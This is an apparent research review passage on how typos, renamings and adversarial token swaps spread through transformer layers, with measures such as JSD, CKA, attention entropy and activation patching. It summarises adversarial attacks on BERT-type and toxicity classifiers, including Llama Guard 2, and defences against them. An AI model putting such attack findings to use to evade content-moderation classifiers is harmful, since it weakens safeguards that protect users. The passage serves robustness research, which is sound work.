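A displacement can be large and still have no effect on the answer, if it lies in directions that the final readout ignores. Researchers can check this at every layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to an intermediate hidden state as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives one probability distribution over the vocabulary for the clean run, p, and one for the perturbed run, q. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

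JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p/m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the vocabulary. JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, if they have no token in common.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used this measure on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. Each pair has an original problem and a variant with either new character names (341 pairs) or numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" (336 pairs). Neither edit changes the correct answer. A pair counts as flipped if the model solves the original but fails on the variant. Han and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which all belong to the late-accumulation group, although Labiosa and colleagues used a newer release of Mistral.

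Between 28.8% and 45.1% of pairs flipped, and changing number formats did more harm than changing names in every model. Llama-3 flipped on 33.5% of pairs, so it lost at least a third of its correct answers to harmless rewording. The same model kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers when Labiosa and colleagues inserted, swapped and mistyped characters. Differences in prompting or scoring may explain part of the gap, since they found that cutting off long answers too early could shift measured accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The flip rate also overstates the net loss because it doesn't count wrong answers that the rewording corrected.

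In the flipped pairs, the predictions diverged more in layers closer to the output. For Mistral, the average JSD of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. The two runs also first differed in their most likely token about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in the others (on average, at layer 9.1 compared with 11.6 in Mistral). Han and colleagues interpret the widening gap as amplification in flipped pairs and attenuation in stable ones.

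The large gap at the last layer is less informative than it looks, because a flipped pair has two different answers by definition. Han and colleagues measured the gap at the answer position, where the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, so the two predictions have to be far apart. How early the gap opens is more interesting, but the logit lens is least reliable in early layers.

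Belrose and colleagues showed how unreliable the logit lens can be. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens so strongly that, at most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the lens's top predictions in early layers are mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, and concludes that these predictions are hard to trust.

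The problem arises because layers encode information differently, while the readout fits only the last layer. As the encoding approaches the final one, the lens can detect a displacement that it missed in earlier layers, so JSD can rise even though the displacement has not grown. Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a linear map and a constant shift to each hidden state. They train both separately for each layer to match the final prediction. Han and colleagues used the plain logit lens, but their comparison of flipped and stable pairs at the same layer is safer than comparing JSD across layers, because both groups go through the same readout.

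### What the amplification index counts

Han and colleagues summarise each JSD curve in a Cascading Amplification Index (CAI). Let Δₗ be the JSD at layer l, let l₀ be the layer where the most likely token first differs, and let L be the last layer. Then

CAI = (number of steps from l₀ to L at which Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ) / (L − l₀)

An index of 1 means that the divergence rises at every step, and 0 means that it never rises. The results for the three models were:

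| Model | Flipped pairs | CAI, flipped | CAI, stable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.560 |

Even in flipped pairs, the divergence rose at only 50% to 62% of the steps, so it did not build up steadily from layer to layer. In Mistral, a CAI of 0.616 instead of 0.545 means one or two more rises over about 20 steps.

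JSD can grow strongly even when CAI is near 0.5, because the index does not measure the size of each step. If JSD rises by 20% at ten steps and falls by 5% at ten others, CAI is 0.5 but JSD ends up 3.7 times as high. If it rises by 1% at nine steps and halves at the tenth, CAI is 0.9 but JSD has fallen by almost half. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B has a late-to-early LRD ratio of 2.90 but a CAI of only 0.5, although the two studies also used different perturbations and different measures of divergence.

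CAI predicts failure only weakly. Its AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher CAI than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is chance. Even in Mistral, the stable pair has the higher CAI about a third of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the layer of first divergence predicted flips better (AUC 0.605) than CAI did.

### Similarity patterns and intrinsic dimension

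Chan and colleagues used two measures that compare all the tokens at a layer as a group. They took 300 Wikipedia passages, altered up to 50% of each in one of six ways, and followed the hidden states through GPT-2.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether the same tokens remain similar to one another in both runs. Let A hold the clean hidden states at one layer, with one row per token, and let B hold the perturbed ones. After subtracting each column's average,

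CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The value is 1 if the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement and falls towards 0 as the arrangements become unrelated. CKA ignores a rotation of the whole set, a uniform change of scale, and any vector that the perturbation adds to every token alike. LRD would register most such shifts. Conversely, CKA can detect changes that cancel in an average. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) therefore uses it alongside cosine similarity, in that case to compare models trained on clean and on noisy data. A few dimensions with very high variance can dominate CKA too, so Chan and colleagues removed the top five before computing it.

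Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions a cloud of hidden states fills locally. The TwoNN method measures, for each of N tokens, the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest:

d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In a cloud of points with many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance from any point, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest. It is typically about 1.6 times as far away in two dimensions and 1.1 times in ten. Unlike LRD and CKA, intrinsic dimension describes each run separately, so a perturbation could move every token without changing the intrinsic dimension.

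Whether a perturbation raises or lowers intrinsic dimension can depend on which tokens' representations are measured. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) computed it over all the tokens of a single passage. Shuffling the tokens within each of 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens raised the peak in the early to middle layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that random text greatly reduces such a peak. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that earlier work of this kind computes the dimension across a whole data set, using only the last token of each passage. They also found, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that intrinsic dimension rises with the average surprise of the next token, so a higher value under perturbation may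 mean only that the text has become less predictable.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, CKA generally fell as they altered more of the text. Random characters and keyboard typos lowered it most, while shuffling tokens within a window left it comparatively high. This ranking is partly an artefact of retokenisation, because CKA pairs tokens by position and can fall when positions shift, even if the words' vectors have hardly changed. This confound affects character noise, typos, word swaps and synonyms, but not token swaps or shuffling. Heavy character noise and typos lowered intrinsic dimension in early layers, whereas random token swaps raised it more than any other perturbation, so intrinsic dimension did not give a consistent ranking either.

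### Optimised swaps against random swaps

Token swaps avoid the retokenisation problem, so they allow a fairer test of whether an adversarial change disturbs the layers more than an accidental one. Chan and colleagues ran their HotFlip-style attack, then made a comparison version with a random vocabulary token at every position the attack had changed.

When tokens were swapped at up to 30% of positions, GPT-2's mean loss rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.52 with random swaps and 11.03 with optimised ones. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.82, so with optimised swaps GPT-2 did worse than uniform guessing. At 5% of positions, the loss was 4.81 with random swaps and 5.38 with optimised ones. Optimised swaps raised the loss more than random ones in all six models that Chan and colleagues tested, four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.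 At 30%, the losses ranged from 8.29 to 8.87 with random swaps and from 9.80 to 11.03 with optimised ones.

The loss may overstate how badly the attack misleads the model. Chan and colleagues define it on the sequence under evaluation, which may be the perturbed one. If the swapped tokens are among those the model must predict, an attacker can raise the loss by choosing unlikely tokens. Their results for character noise also suggest that the loss partly depends on the text being scored. When they raised the share of altered characters from 30% to 50%, the loss fell from 7.21 to 6.73, even though GPT-2's generated text differed more from its clean output.

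In GPT-2's internal representations, Chan and colleagues found that the optimised swaps led to lower CKA and a larger increase in intrinsic dimension than the random ones. They tested only GPT-2, with up to 30% of positions changed. The result shows that the choice of token matters beyond the number and position of the edits, but not that GPT-2's layers amplify adversarial changes more strongly. HotFlip's estimate of the rise in loss grows with the distance between the old and new embeddings, so the optimised swaps may start with a larger displacement that the layers amplify no more than a random one. To test whether amplification differs, an experimenter would have to match the swaps by the size of the embedding change as well as by position.

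### Small steps in embedding space

Replacing a token can shift its embedding by widely varying distances, even when the experimenter tries to keep the shift small. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) took a BERT model trained to classify film reviews and replaced single input tokens with the most similar entry in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. Replacing a rare token moved the embeddings further than replacing a common one. Conti and colleagues suggest that common tokens are more likely to have close neighbours with a similar meaning, and that training leaves rare tokens with poorer embeddings. A swap or typo in a rare word may therefore start with a larger displacement, before any layer has amplified it.

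A replacement that causes only a small shift can still change the meaning. The replacements with the smallest shifts mostly involved punctuation and numbers, including "two", "three" and "4". Swapping one number for another rarely matters in a film review, but it would change the correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

Conti and colleagues also followed the five least disruptive replacements in each of 500 reviews through BERT's 12 layers. On average, the distance between the clean and perturbed hidden states rose with depth, then dropped at the last layer. They attribute the drop to classification training, which adapts that layer to the task. Because the distance is absolute, it could rise simply because the hidden states get larger, but this is less likely in BERT than in newer models because BERT normalises its residual stream after every sublayer. The rise may still come partly from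 the change spreading to other tokens. The results also varied more from case to case in deeper layers, so the distance may not have risen for every replacement.

By adding vectors, researchers can control a perturbation's size and direction separately. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) perturbed embeddings along a model's singular directions, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the Jacobian stretches them. At size 0.1, perturbations along the top direction grew more than those along weakly stretched directions, as the linear theory predicts. At size 10⁻¹⁰, direction hardly mattered, and all the perturbations reached very large gains in the later layers.

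The paper attributes those very large gains to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, combined with amplification through depth. If a model calculates with about seven significant digits, a rounding difference in a later layer can be far larger than an initial perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing it by that perturbation gives an enormous gain. These gains do not apply to typos, because a misspelled word changes the embeddings by far more than any rounding error.

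Perturbations can also start growing partway through the model. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) examined perturbations at intermediate layers and found that shallow layers tended to shrink small differences while deeper layers tended to enlarge them. This resembles the curves of the Qwen models, where LRD faded after an early peak and then built up again. Such a model cannot be described by using the same gain for every layer, and the same perturbation may look harmless or dangerous depending on the last layer measured.

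The first step of the explanation therefore holds only for some models and inputs. The effect of most kinds of noise grows through the layers in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 but partly fades in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B. The effect of homophones partly fades in all five models. Models can also make errors without LRD growing. When Labiosa and colleagues inserted, swapped or mistyped characters, Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72% of its correct answers, far fewer than Llama-3, even though its LRD at the last layer was about a quarter of Llama-3's.

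## How perturbations spread or redirect attention

The size of a displacement alone does not determine whether the answer is wrong, as Phi-3.5's errors show. According to the second step of the explanation, attention dilution in the late layers causes the damage.

### Dilution and diversion

Each attention sublayer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. A head gives every token j a score sⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

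aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Suppose one relevant token has a score of 4 and nine irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the relevant token receives 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or 0.86, of the attention weight. Lowering its score to 2 dilutes its share to 7.4 / (7.4 + 9), or 0.45, and the nine irrelevant tokens split the rest. Raising all nine irrelevant scores by 2 would have the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

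Normalised entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weight over n tokens:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ / log n

It is 0 if one token has all the weight and 1 if all tokens have the same weight. In the example, it rises from 0.31 to 0.82 as the relevant token's score drops.

Attention can also fail by diversion, where a wrong token gains a high score. The table compares the two kinds of failure for the same ten tokens:

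| Case | Weight of relevant token | Highest weight of a wrong token | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: relevant token at 4, others at 0 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Relevant token drops to 2 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| One wrong token rises to 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| One wrong token rises to 6 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Relevant and wrong token exchange scores | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

When the wrong token's score rises to 6, entropy falls below its clean value even though the relevant token has lost most of its weight. When the two tokens swap scores, entropy does not change. Higher entropy can therefore indicate dilution, but unchanged or lower entropy does not mean attention is intact.

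Dilution also makes diversion easier. A wrong token with a score of 4 receives 0.47 of the attention weight if the relevant token's score is still 4, but 0.78 if the relevant token's score has dropped to 2.

Extra tokens also dilute attention, but only slightly. If a typo splits an irrelevant word into three pieces that all score 0, the relevant token's weight falls from 0.86 to 0.83. Length alone would reduce it to 0.45 only if there were about 67 irrelevant tokens instead of nine.

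### How an earlier displacement reaches the scores

A head computes the query q and the keys kⱼ from the hidden states, and the score is

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √m

where m is the number of entries in each vector. If earlier layers have displaced the hidden states, the score changes by

Δsⱼ = (Δq · kⱼ + q · Δkⱼ + Δq · Δkⱼ) / √m

A displacement at the relevant token changes its key and can lower its attention score, which causes dilution. A displacement at an irrelevant token can raise that token's score, which causes diversion. A displacement at the reading position changes the query, so it can change every score at once. By the late layers, attention has usually carried the displacement to many positions, and all three effects can occur together.

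A late head can attend to the wrong token even though its weights are sound. The matrices that produce its queries and keys are the same in the clean and perturbed runs, but the hidden states they act on differ. Suppose that, in the film-review classifier, a late head's query matches the keys of words of praise. For "beautiful", the earlier layers produce a hidden state that gives a score of 4. For "beuatiful", they must reconstruct the meaning from fragments. If the resulting key's component along the query is half as large, the score falls to 2, and more of the head's attention goes to other tokens.

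Wrong attention weights affect the rest of the model only by changing the head's output by Σ Δaⱼvⱼ, where Δaⱼ is the change in the weight on token j and vⱼ is that token's value vector. *Beyond Logits* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, notes that this change always lies in the span of the value vectors. It adds that value vectors in deep layers often vary in only a few directions, which restricts the change further. A badly wrong attention pattern in a late layer can therefore have almost no effect on the head's output if the value vectors are nearly the same.

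### Why entropy is hard to read in real models

Attention entropy differs widely between models even on clean text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that unnormalised entropy in the 24-layer OPT-1.3B fell steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1, equivalent to an even spread over about 50 tokens, to 0.79 at layer 23, or about two tokens. In a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, attention was focused in the early layers, diffuse in the middle and focused again late, at 1.02 nats in layer 14. GPT-2 ended at 2.32 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about ten tokens.

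Attention in GPT-2's late layers is already diffuse before any perturbation. The paper suggests this may explain why structural markers inserted into the text affect GPT-2 so much, since any token that attracts concentrated attention then has a large influence. If so, perturbations may divert attention especially easily in models whose late attention is diffuse.

Attention sinks complicate the measurement further. A sink is a token, usually the first in the sequence, that receives a large share of the attention weight regardless of its meaning. In the same paper's measurements, LLaMA and OPT seemed to attend far more strongly over a distance of 100 tokens than over five, because the position measured at 100 tokens coincided with the start of the sequence. A sink can also hide a loss of attention to a relevant token. Suppose a sink has 0.90 of the weight, the relevant token has 0.08 and eight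 others share 0.02 equally. If 0.07 moves from the relevant token to the sink, normalised entropy falls from 0.18 to 0.08, even though the relevant token has lost seven eighths of its weight.

Attention entropy can rise without the model becoming less certain of its answer. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) followed several models as they answered questions and found that attention entropy rose during generation in all of them, while the entropy of the next-token prediction fell in some and rose in others. Part of the rise in attention entropy may be due to the text getting longer, which gives the model more tokens to attend to.

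### Which heads change in GPT-2

Chan and colleagues measured normalised entropy in each of GPT-2's 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) on clean text and on text with a perturbation rate of 30%. They then compared the change in entropy with four scores for what a head does:

- The previous-token score is the average weight a head gives to the token just before the current one.
- The duplicate score is the weight it gives to an earlier copy of the current token, in a random sequence that appears twice.
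- The induction score is the weight it gives to the token that followed the earlier copy, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence.
- The copying score is the share of tokens for which the head, when it attends to a token, most strongly promotes that same token (or ranks it in the top five) as the output.

In a separate test, they patched the output of each head and measured how much of the loss this recovered. The table gives the rank correlations across heads for the two perturbations that allow patching:

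| Score | Entropy change, token swaps | Entropy change, shuffling | Loss recovery, token swaps | Loss recovery, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.47 | −0.67 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Duplicate | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Induction | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Copying | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Across all six perturbations, the correlation between induction score and entropy change ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. This is probably because an induction head needs an earlier match for the current token. If the perturbation destroys the match, the head has no clear target and its attention spreads. A previous-token head always has a target, because even in shuffled text some token comes before the current one.

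These are correlations between rankings of heads, so they do not show that attention became more diffuse overall. The correlation for induction would be positive even if entropy fell in every head, as long as it fell least in the induction heads. The correlations also pool all the layers. When Chan and colleagues computed them within each layer, the results varied considerably and did not show that attention is diluted in late layers in particular.

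The patching results fit the dilution account poorly. Induction heads tended to have the largest rises in entropy, but restoring them recovered no more of the loss than restoring other heads. Restoring copying heads recovered the most, and their entropy changed much less consistently. Copying still correlated with recovery after Chan and colleagues controlled for a head's layer and the size of its weights, with partial correlations of 0.73 for token swaps and 0.51 for shuffling. They caution that this does not prove that copying is what matters.

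Patching a head's output restores both its attention weights and its values. After a token swap, a copying head can attend to the right position and still promote the wrong token, because the swap put the wrong token there. Patching that head's output may therefore recover the original behavior even if the swap didn't change its attention weights.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers disagreed about whether attention weights reveal the causes of a model's output before anyone used them to study perturbations in large language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text models with an attention layer. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that they could often substitute very different weights with almost no change in the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter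 replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a trained model would not necessarily produce these substitute weights, because they were chosen separately for each input with the rest of the model held fixed. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. Attention weights may be enough to give a plausible account of how the model combined its inputs, but if an explanation has to identify what caused the answer, the fact that different weights can produce the same answer is a serious problem.

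In Transformers, alternative attention weights that give the same output must exist for long enough inputs. A GPT-2 head has value vectors with 64 entries. In a text of 100 tokens, the weights can vary in 99 independent ways, because they have to add up to one. At least 35 of these leave the head's output the same, as long as no weight becomes negative. An experimenter could therefore measure a clear change in attention even though the head's output has not changed.

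Large changes in attention also don't reliably mark the parts of a model that affect its answers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changed attention across many layers, while the components with the greatest estimated causal effect were in a few. That study changed the model, not the input, but the same mismatch appears between entropy and recovery in GPT-2's heads. To test whether wrong attention causes an error, an experimenter has to change the attention weights and see whether the answer changes.

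### Putting clean attention into an adversarial run

Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, using a 24-layer BERT classifier, which is small by current standards. They attacked the classifier and kept the adversarial texts whose tokens lined up one for one with those of the original. They then ran the classifier on the adversarial text, but replaced its attention weights at every layer with those recorded from the original text. The hidden states and value vectors still came from the adversarial text.

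The classifier had misclassified all of these texts. With clean attention, it classified 87% to 91% of them correctly, depending on the attack. The figures were 76% to 83% for a version adapted by prefix-tuning (which trains only added vectors at each layer) and 94% to 100% for one adapted by prompt-tuning (which trains only added vectors at the input).

Some of this recovery may not be specific to attention. The attacks stopped once the wrong label had a confidence above 0.6, so many texts may have been only slightly past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can flip the label back. Two other results in the paper indicate how large this effect could be. Randomly switching off 10% of the neurons in the fine-tuned model corrected 41% to 53% of adversarial product reviews. A second model trained on the same data correctly classified 42% to 59% of the reviews that had fooled the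 first. Clean attention did much better than either, but the comparison is rough because the sets of texts differed.

The experiment is good evidence that these errors depend on attention weights, but it doesn't show which layers' weights matter, because Shen and colleagues replaced them in all 24 layers at once. Clean weights also carry information about the original words, since the model computed them from those words. And the one-for-one matching excludes most misspellings that break a word into more pieces. The reverse experiment, putting adversarial attention into a clean run, would test whether wrong attention alone can cause an error.

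Shen and colleagues also took the five tokens that received the most attention in each of the last six layers, joined them into a short text and ran the sentiment classifier on it. On product reviews, the classifier's confidence differed by 0.37 on average between the clean text's top tokens and the adversarial text's. The difference was 0.19 when they instead randomly masked 10% of the words in the clean text. They conclude that adversarial texts divert attention to tokens that are irrelevant to the task.

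However, the two short texts can differ even if attention has not moved, because the attacker has changed some of the words. In one example, the attack changed the first word of a review from "Great" to "Grande". If the model attended strongly to the first word in both runs, the top tokens would still express different sentiments.

### Masking the tokens that receive the most attention

Shen and colleagues built a defence on these observations, called dynamic attention. At each layer, it adds up the attention that every token receives from all heads and positions. For classification with fine-tuned BERT, it then masks the tokens with the highest totals by setting their weights to zero. The number of masked tokens is chosen at random for each layer and run, between 10% and 20% of the text's length. In the "Grande" review, which also had "iike" in place of "love", the defence masked "Grande"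 in layer 22 and the fragment "ii" in layer 24, and the classifier gave the right label.

Masking the most attended tokens should reduce these errors if the perturbation diverts attention to the wrong tokens, but increase them if it dilutes attention, because masking removes the remaining peaks. The results support diversion when the attacker prepared the texts on an undefended copy of the model. Only 33% to 38% of those texts still fooled fine-tuned BERT with dynamic attention, which applies this masking, while clean accuracy stayed at 93%. With random dropout of neurons instead, 47% to 59% of the attacks still succeeded, so masking the most attended tokens did more than add randomness.

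The defence is much weaker if the attacker can query the defended model directly. Against fine-tuned BERT, two of the three attacks then succeeded slightly more often than without the defence:

| Attack on product reviews | No defence | Dynamic attention, direct attack | Dynamic attention, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (character edits and word swaps) | 38.1% | 41.9% | 38.4% |
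| TextFooler (synonyms) | 47.5% | 52.9% | 33.5% |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 61.3% | 55.3% | 33.0% |

The first two columns give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The last column covers only texts that had fooled the undefended model and gives the share that also fooled the defended one, so its baseline is 100%. On a spam-detection data set, dynamic attention did lower the success rate of direct attacks, from 32–44% to 13–16%, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the attacker. Even transferred attacks succeed more often when repeated, because the masking changes from run to run. When an attacker could submit each TextFooler example ten times, the success rate rose from 33.5% to 47.5%.

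Researchers have continued to manipulate attention directly, including in image models. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) removes adversarial noise from images by adjusting the pixels so that the attention pattern moves back towards that of clean images. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks object detectors by optimising image perturbations to spread out the attention of the last encoder layer, and detection collapses within a few steps. Targeting that layer alone worked as well as targeting all six, because its output goes directly to the decoder. Diluted attention in a late layer can therefore accompany total failure when an attacker deliberately causes the dilution, but this does not show that ordinary text attacks work the same way.

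### Reducing the influence of outlying values

*ProTransformer*, from 2024, leaves the attention scores alone and changes how a head combines the values. An ordinary attention output is the vector z that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances:

Σ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖²

Because the distances are squared, one value vector far from the others can pull z a long way. ProTransformer replaces the square with a penalty that stops growing beyond a threshold γ. It starts from the ordinary average and repeatedly computes

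z ← Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ, with wⱼ = max(1/‖vⱼ − z‖ − 1/γ, 0)

Suppose ten tokens have equal weights. Nine have a value of 0, and the perturbed one has a value of 10, so the ordinary average is 1. With γ = 4, the nine tokens are at distance 1 from that average and get w = 0.75, while the perturbed token is at distance 9 and gets w = 0. After one step, the output returns to 0.

The method needs no retraining. On AG News, a data set of news articles on four topics, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Under three other attacks, BERT gained 13 to 17 points. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, gained 11.4 points under TextFooler but only 1.8 under TextBugger. Combining the method with adversarial training brought BERT's accuracy under TextFooler to 56.8%, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training alone. With the usual three steps,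 BERT took 14.3 milliseconds per input instead of 6.1.

These gains are evidence about values more than about attention weights. The correction pulls the output toward the values that hold most of the weight, so it can worsen the effect of diverted attention. If a wrong token has a value of 10 and 0.87 of the weight, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the ordinary output is 8.7. The correction discards the other tokens as outliers and returns 10. ProTransformer can therefore help against a perturbed token with a modest weight and an unusual value, but it cannot repair a head that attends mainly to the wrong token.

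### Switching off vulnerable heads

A later approach removes whole heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and attacked them with gradient-guided word substitutions. The classifiers got almost none of the successfully attacked texts right. Furniturewala and Zubiaga then set the output of one head at a time to zero and looked for the head whose removal lowered the loss most on the attacked texts:

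| Model and data | Most vulnerable head's layer | Accuracy regained by removing that head |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw (human-written comments) | 9 of 12 | 50.5 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 6 of 12 | 70.4 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen (machine-generated statements) | 9 of 12 | 23.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 6 of 12 | 23.5 points |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 1 of 32 | 37.3 points |

Attention heads chosen on one half of the attacked texts worked about equally well on the other half for BERT and RoBERTa. But the large gains on Jigsaw do not mean that the classifiers recovered their ability to recognise toxic comments. Only 7.9% of comments were toxic in the set the attacked texts came from, so most successful attacks had made a harmless comment look toxic. A classifier that loses its main toxicity detector labels more comments as harmless, which is enough to correct those errors.

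Furniturewala and Zubiaga's test with different shares of toxic comments supports this reading. Removing RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads produced a gain of 87.1 points when 10% of the attacked comments were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the removal corrected about 97% of the attacked harmless comments and almost none of the attacked toxic ones. For BERT, the implied shares were about 74% and almost none. Removing the heads also reduced clean accuracy more as the share of toxic comments rose, by up to 36.9 points for RoBERTa.

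On ToxiGen, the gains were smaller but less one-sided. The same calculation gives about 34% of harmless and 13% of toxic statements for BERT, and 26% and 40% for RoBERTa. A shift towards one label cannot produce gains in both classes, so some heads seem to contribute to the errors on this dataset. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure the attention weights, and zeroing a head's output removes the effects of its values as well as those of its attention weights. The positions of the heads also fit poorly with an explanation centred on late layers, since four of the five most vulnerable heads in Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, were in the first two layers.

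### Noise in the training data

Attention can also stay almost the same while a model gets worse. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on clean data and on data with typos, grammatical errors or wrong labels, then ran both versions of each model on the same clean test inputs. The two versions' attention weights differed little, and most of the difference was in the early layers of the two smaller models and the early to middle layers of Llama-2.

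Wrong labels reduced accuracy the most. With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy in classifying reviews fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. The hidden states generally changed most in later layers, and the paper's interpretation is that noise mainly alters what the feed-forward sublayers compute. Typos in the training data hardly affected accuracy in this task, so stable attention is unsurprising in that case.

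This does not contradict Shen and colleagues' result. The fine-tuning study compares two models on the same clean text, and typos in the training data act by slightly changing a model's weights over many updates. A perturbation study instead compares one model's responses to two texts, and a typo in the input displaces the hidden states directly. The fine-tuning result does show that a model can answer wrongly without a large change in attention, so attention has to be tested separately for each kind of error.

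The second step of the explanation is therefore only partly right. Wrong attention contributes to many adversarial errors in BERT classifiers, since restoring the clean weights usually restores the answer. But the success of masking the most attended tokens suggests that perturbations redirect attention more than they spread it out, and neither the substitution experiment nor the results for individual heads show that the problem lies specifically in the late layers. There is even less evidence for current generative models.

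## Which layers cause the wrong answer

Shen and colleagues restored clean attention weights in all 24 layers of BERT at once, whereas activation patching can test one layer at a time. If, in a deeper model, copying a clean state into layer 5 restores the correct answer but copying one into layer 25 does not, the error stopped being reversible somewhere between those layers.

### Patching one layer at a time

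The experimenter collects inputs that the model answers correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, because only these have a correct answer to restore. After aligning the tokens of the two versions, they patch one layer of the perturbed run by replacing its hidden states with those from the clean run, then count how many answers become correct. Repeating this at every layer shows what share of the failures each layer's patch corrects.

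The need for alignment limits which perturbations an experiment can use. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted prompts by deleting words, replacing them with function words, misspelling them by shuffling their letters, or inserting irrelevant sentences. When they patched their pretrained models, they used only the replacements and misspellings.

Results also depend on which positions the patch covers. If it overwrites every position of the prompt, the later layers compute what they would have computed in the clean run, so the next token is the clean one whichever layer was patched. The choice of layer can matter only if the model writes more tokens. Each new token passes through the stack from the first layer, and up to the patched layer it still attends to the perturbed prompt. This affects very few layers after a patch at layer 1, but almost all of them after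 a patch at layer 30. The procedure therefore favours early patches on arithmetic word problems, which need long written answers. A patch that covers only the last position favours late layers, because after an early patch, attention brings the perturbation back from the other positions.

Counting recovered answers is easy to interpret but coarse. A patch that raises the correct answer's lead over the wrong one from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as a recovery, but one that raises it from −5 to −0.2 does not. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, measures restoration in logits (the scores before the softmax) because they vary more smoothly than probabilities. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption can change which parts of a model seem important. It also gives tentative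 evidence that some corruptions push a model into states unlike those it normally reaches. Patching carries a similar risk because it combines clean and perturbed states in a way that ordinary inputs might never produce.

Copying clean states into a perturbed run shows which states are enough to restore the correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the experimenter has to copy perturbed states into a clean run to find out which states are necessary for that answer.

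### A ceiling and a floor

Labiosa and colleagues ran two controls for each model. They patched all layers at once, which gives an upper bound on what any single layer could recover, and they inserted random noise instead of the clean state, which gives a lower bound.

A perfect patch of all layers would reproduce the clean run and recover every answer. If patching all layers recovers only 60% of answers, the procedure failed to restore the clean computation in the other 40% of cases, perhaps because the tokens didn't line up or the patch missed some positions. In those cases, a failed single-layer patch is not evidence about that layer. Labiosa and colleagues therefore count a model's results as confirmed only if its ceiling, the share of answers recovered by patching all layers, is at least 80%.

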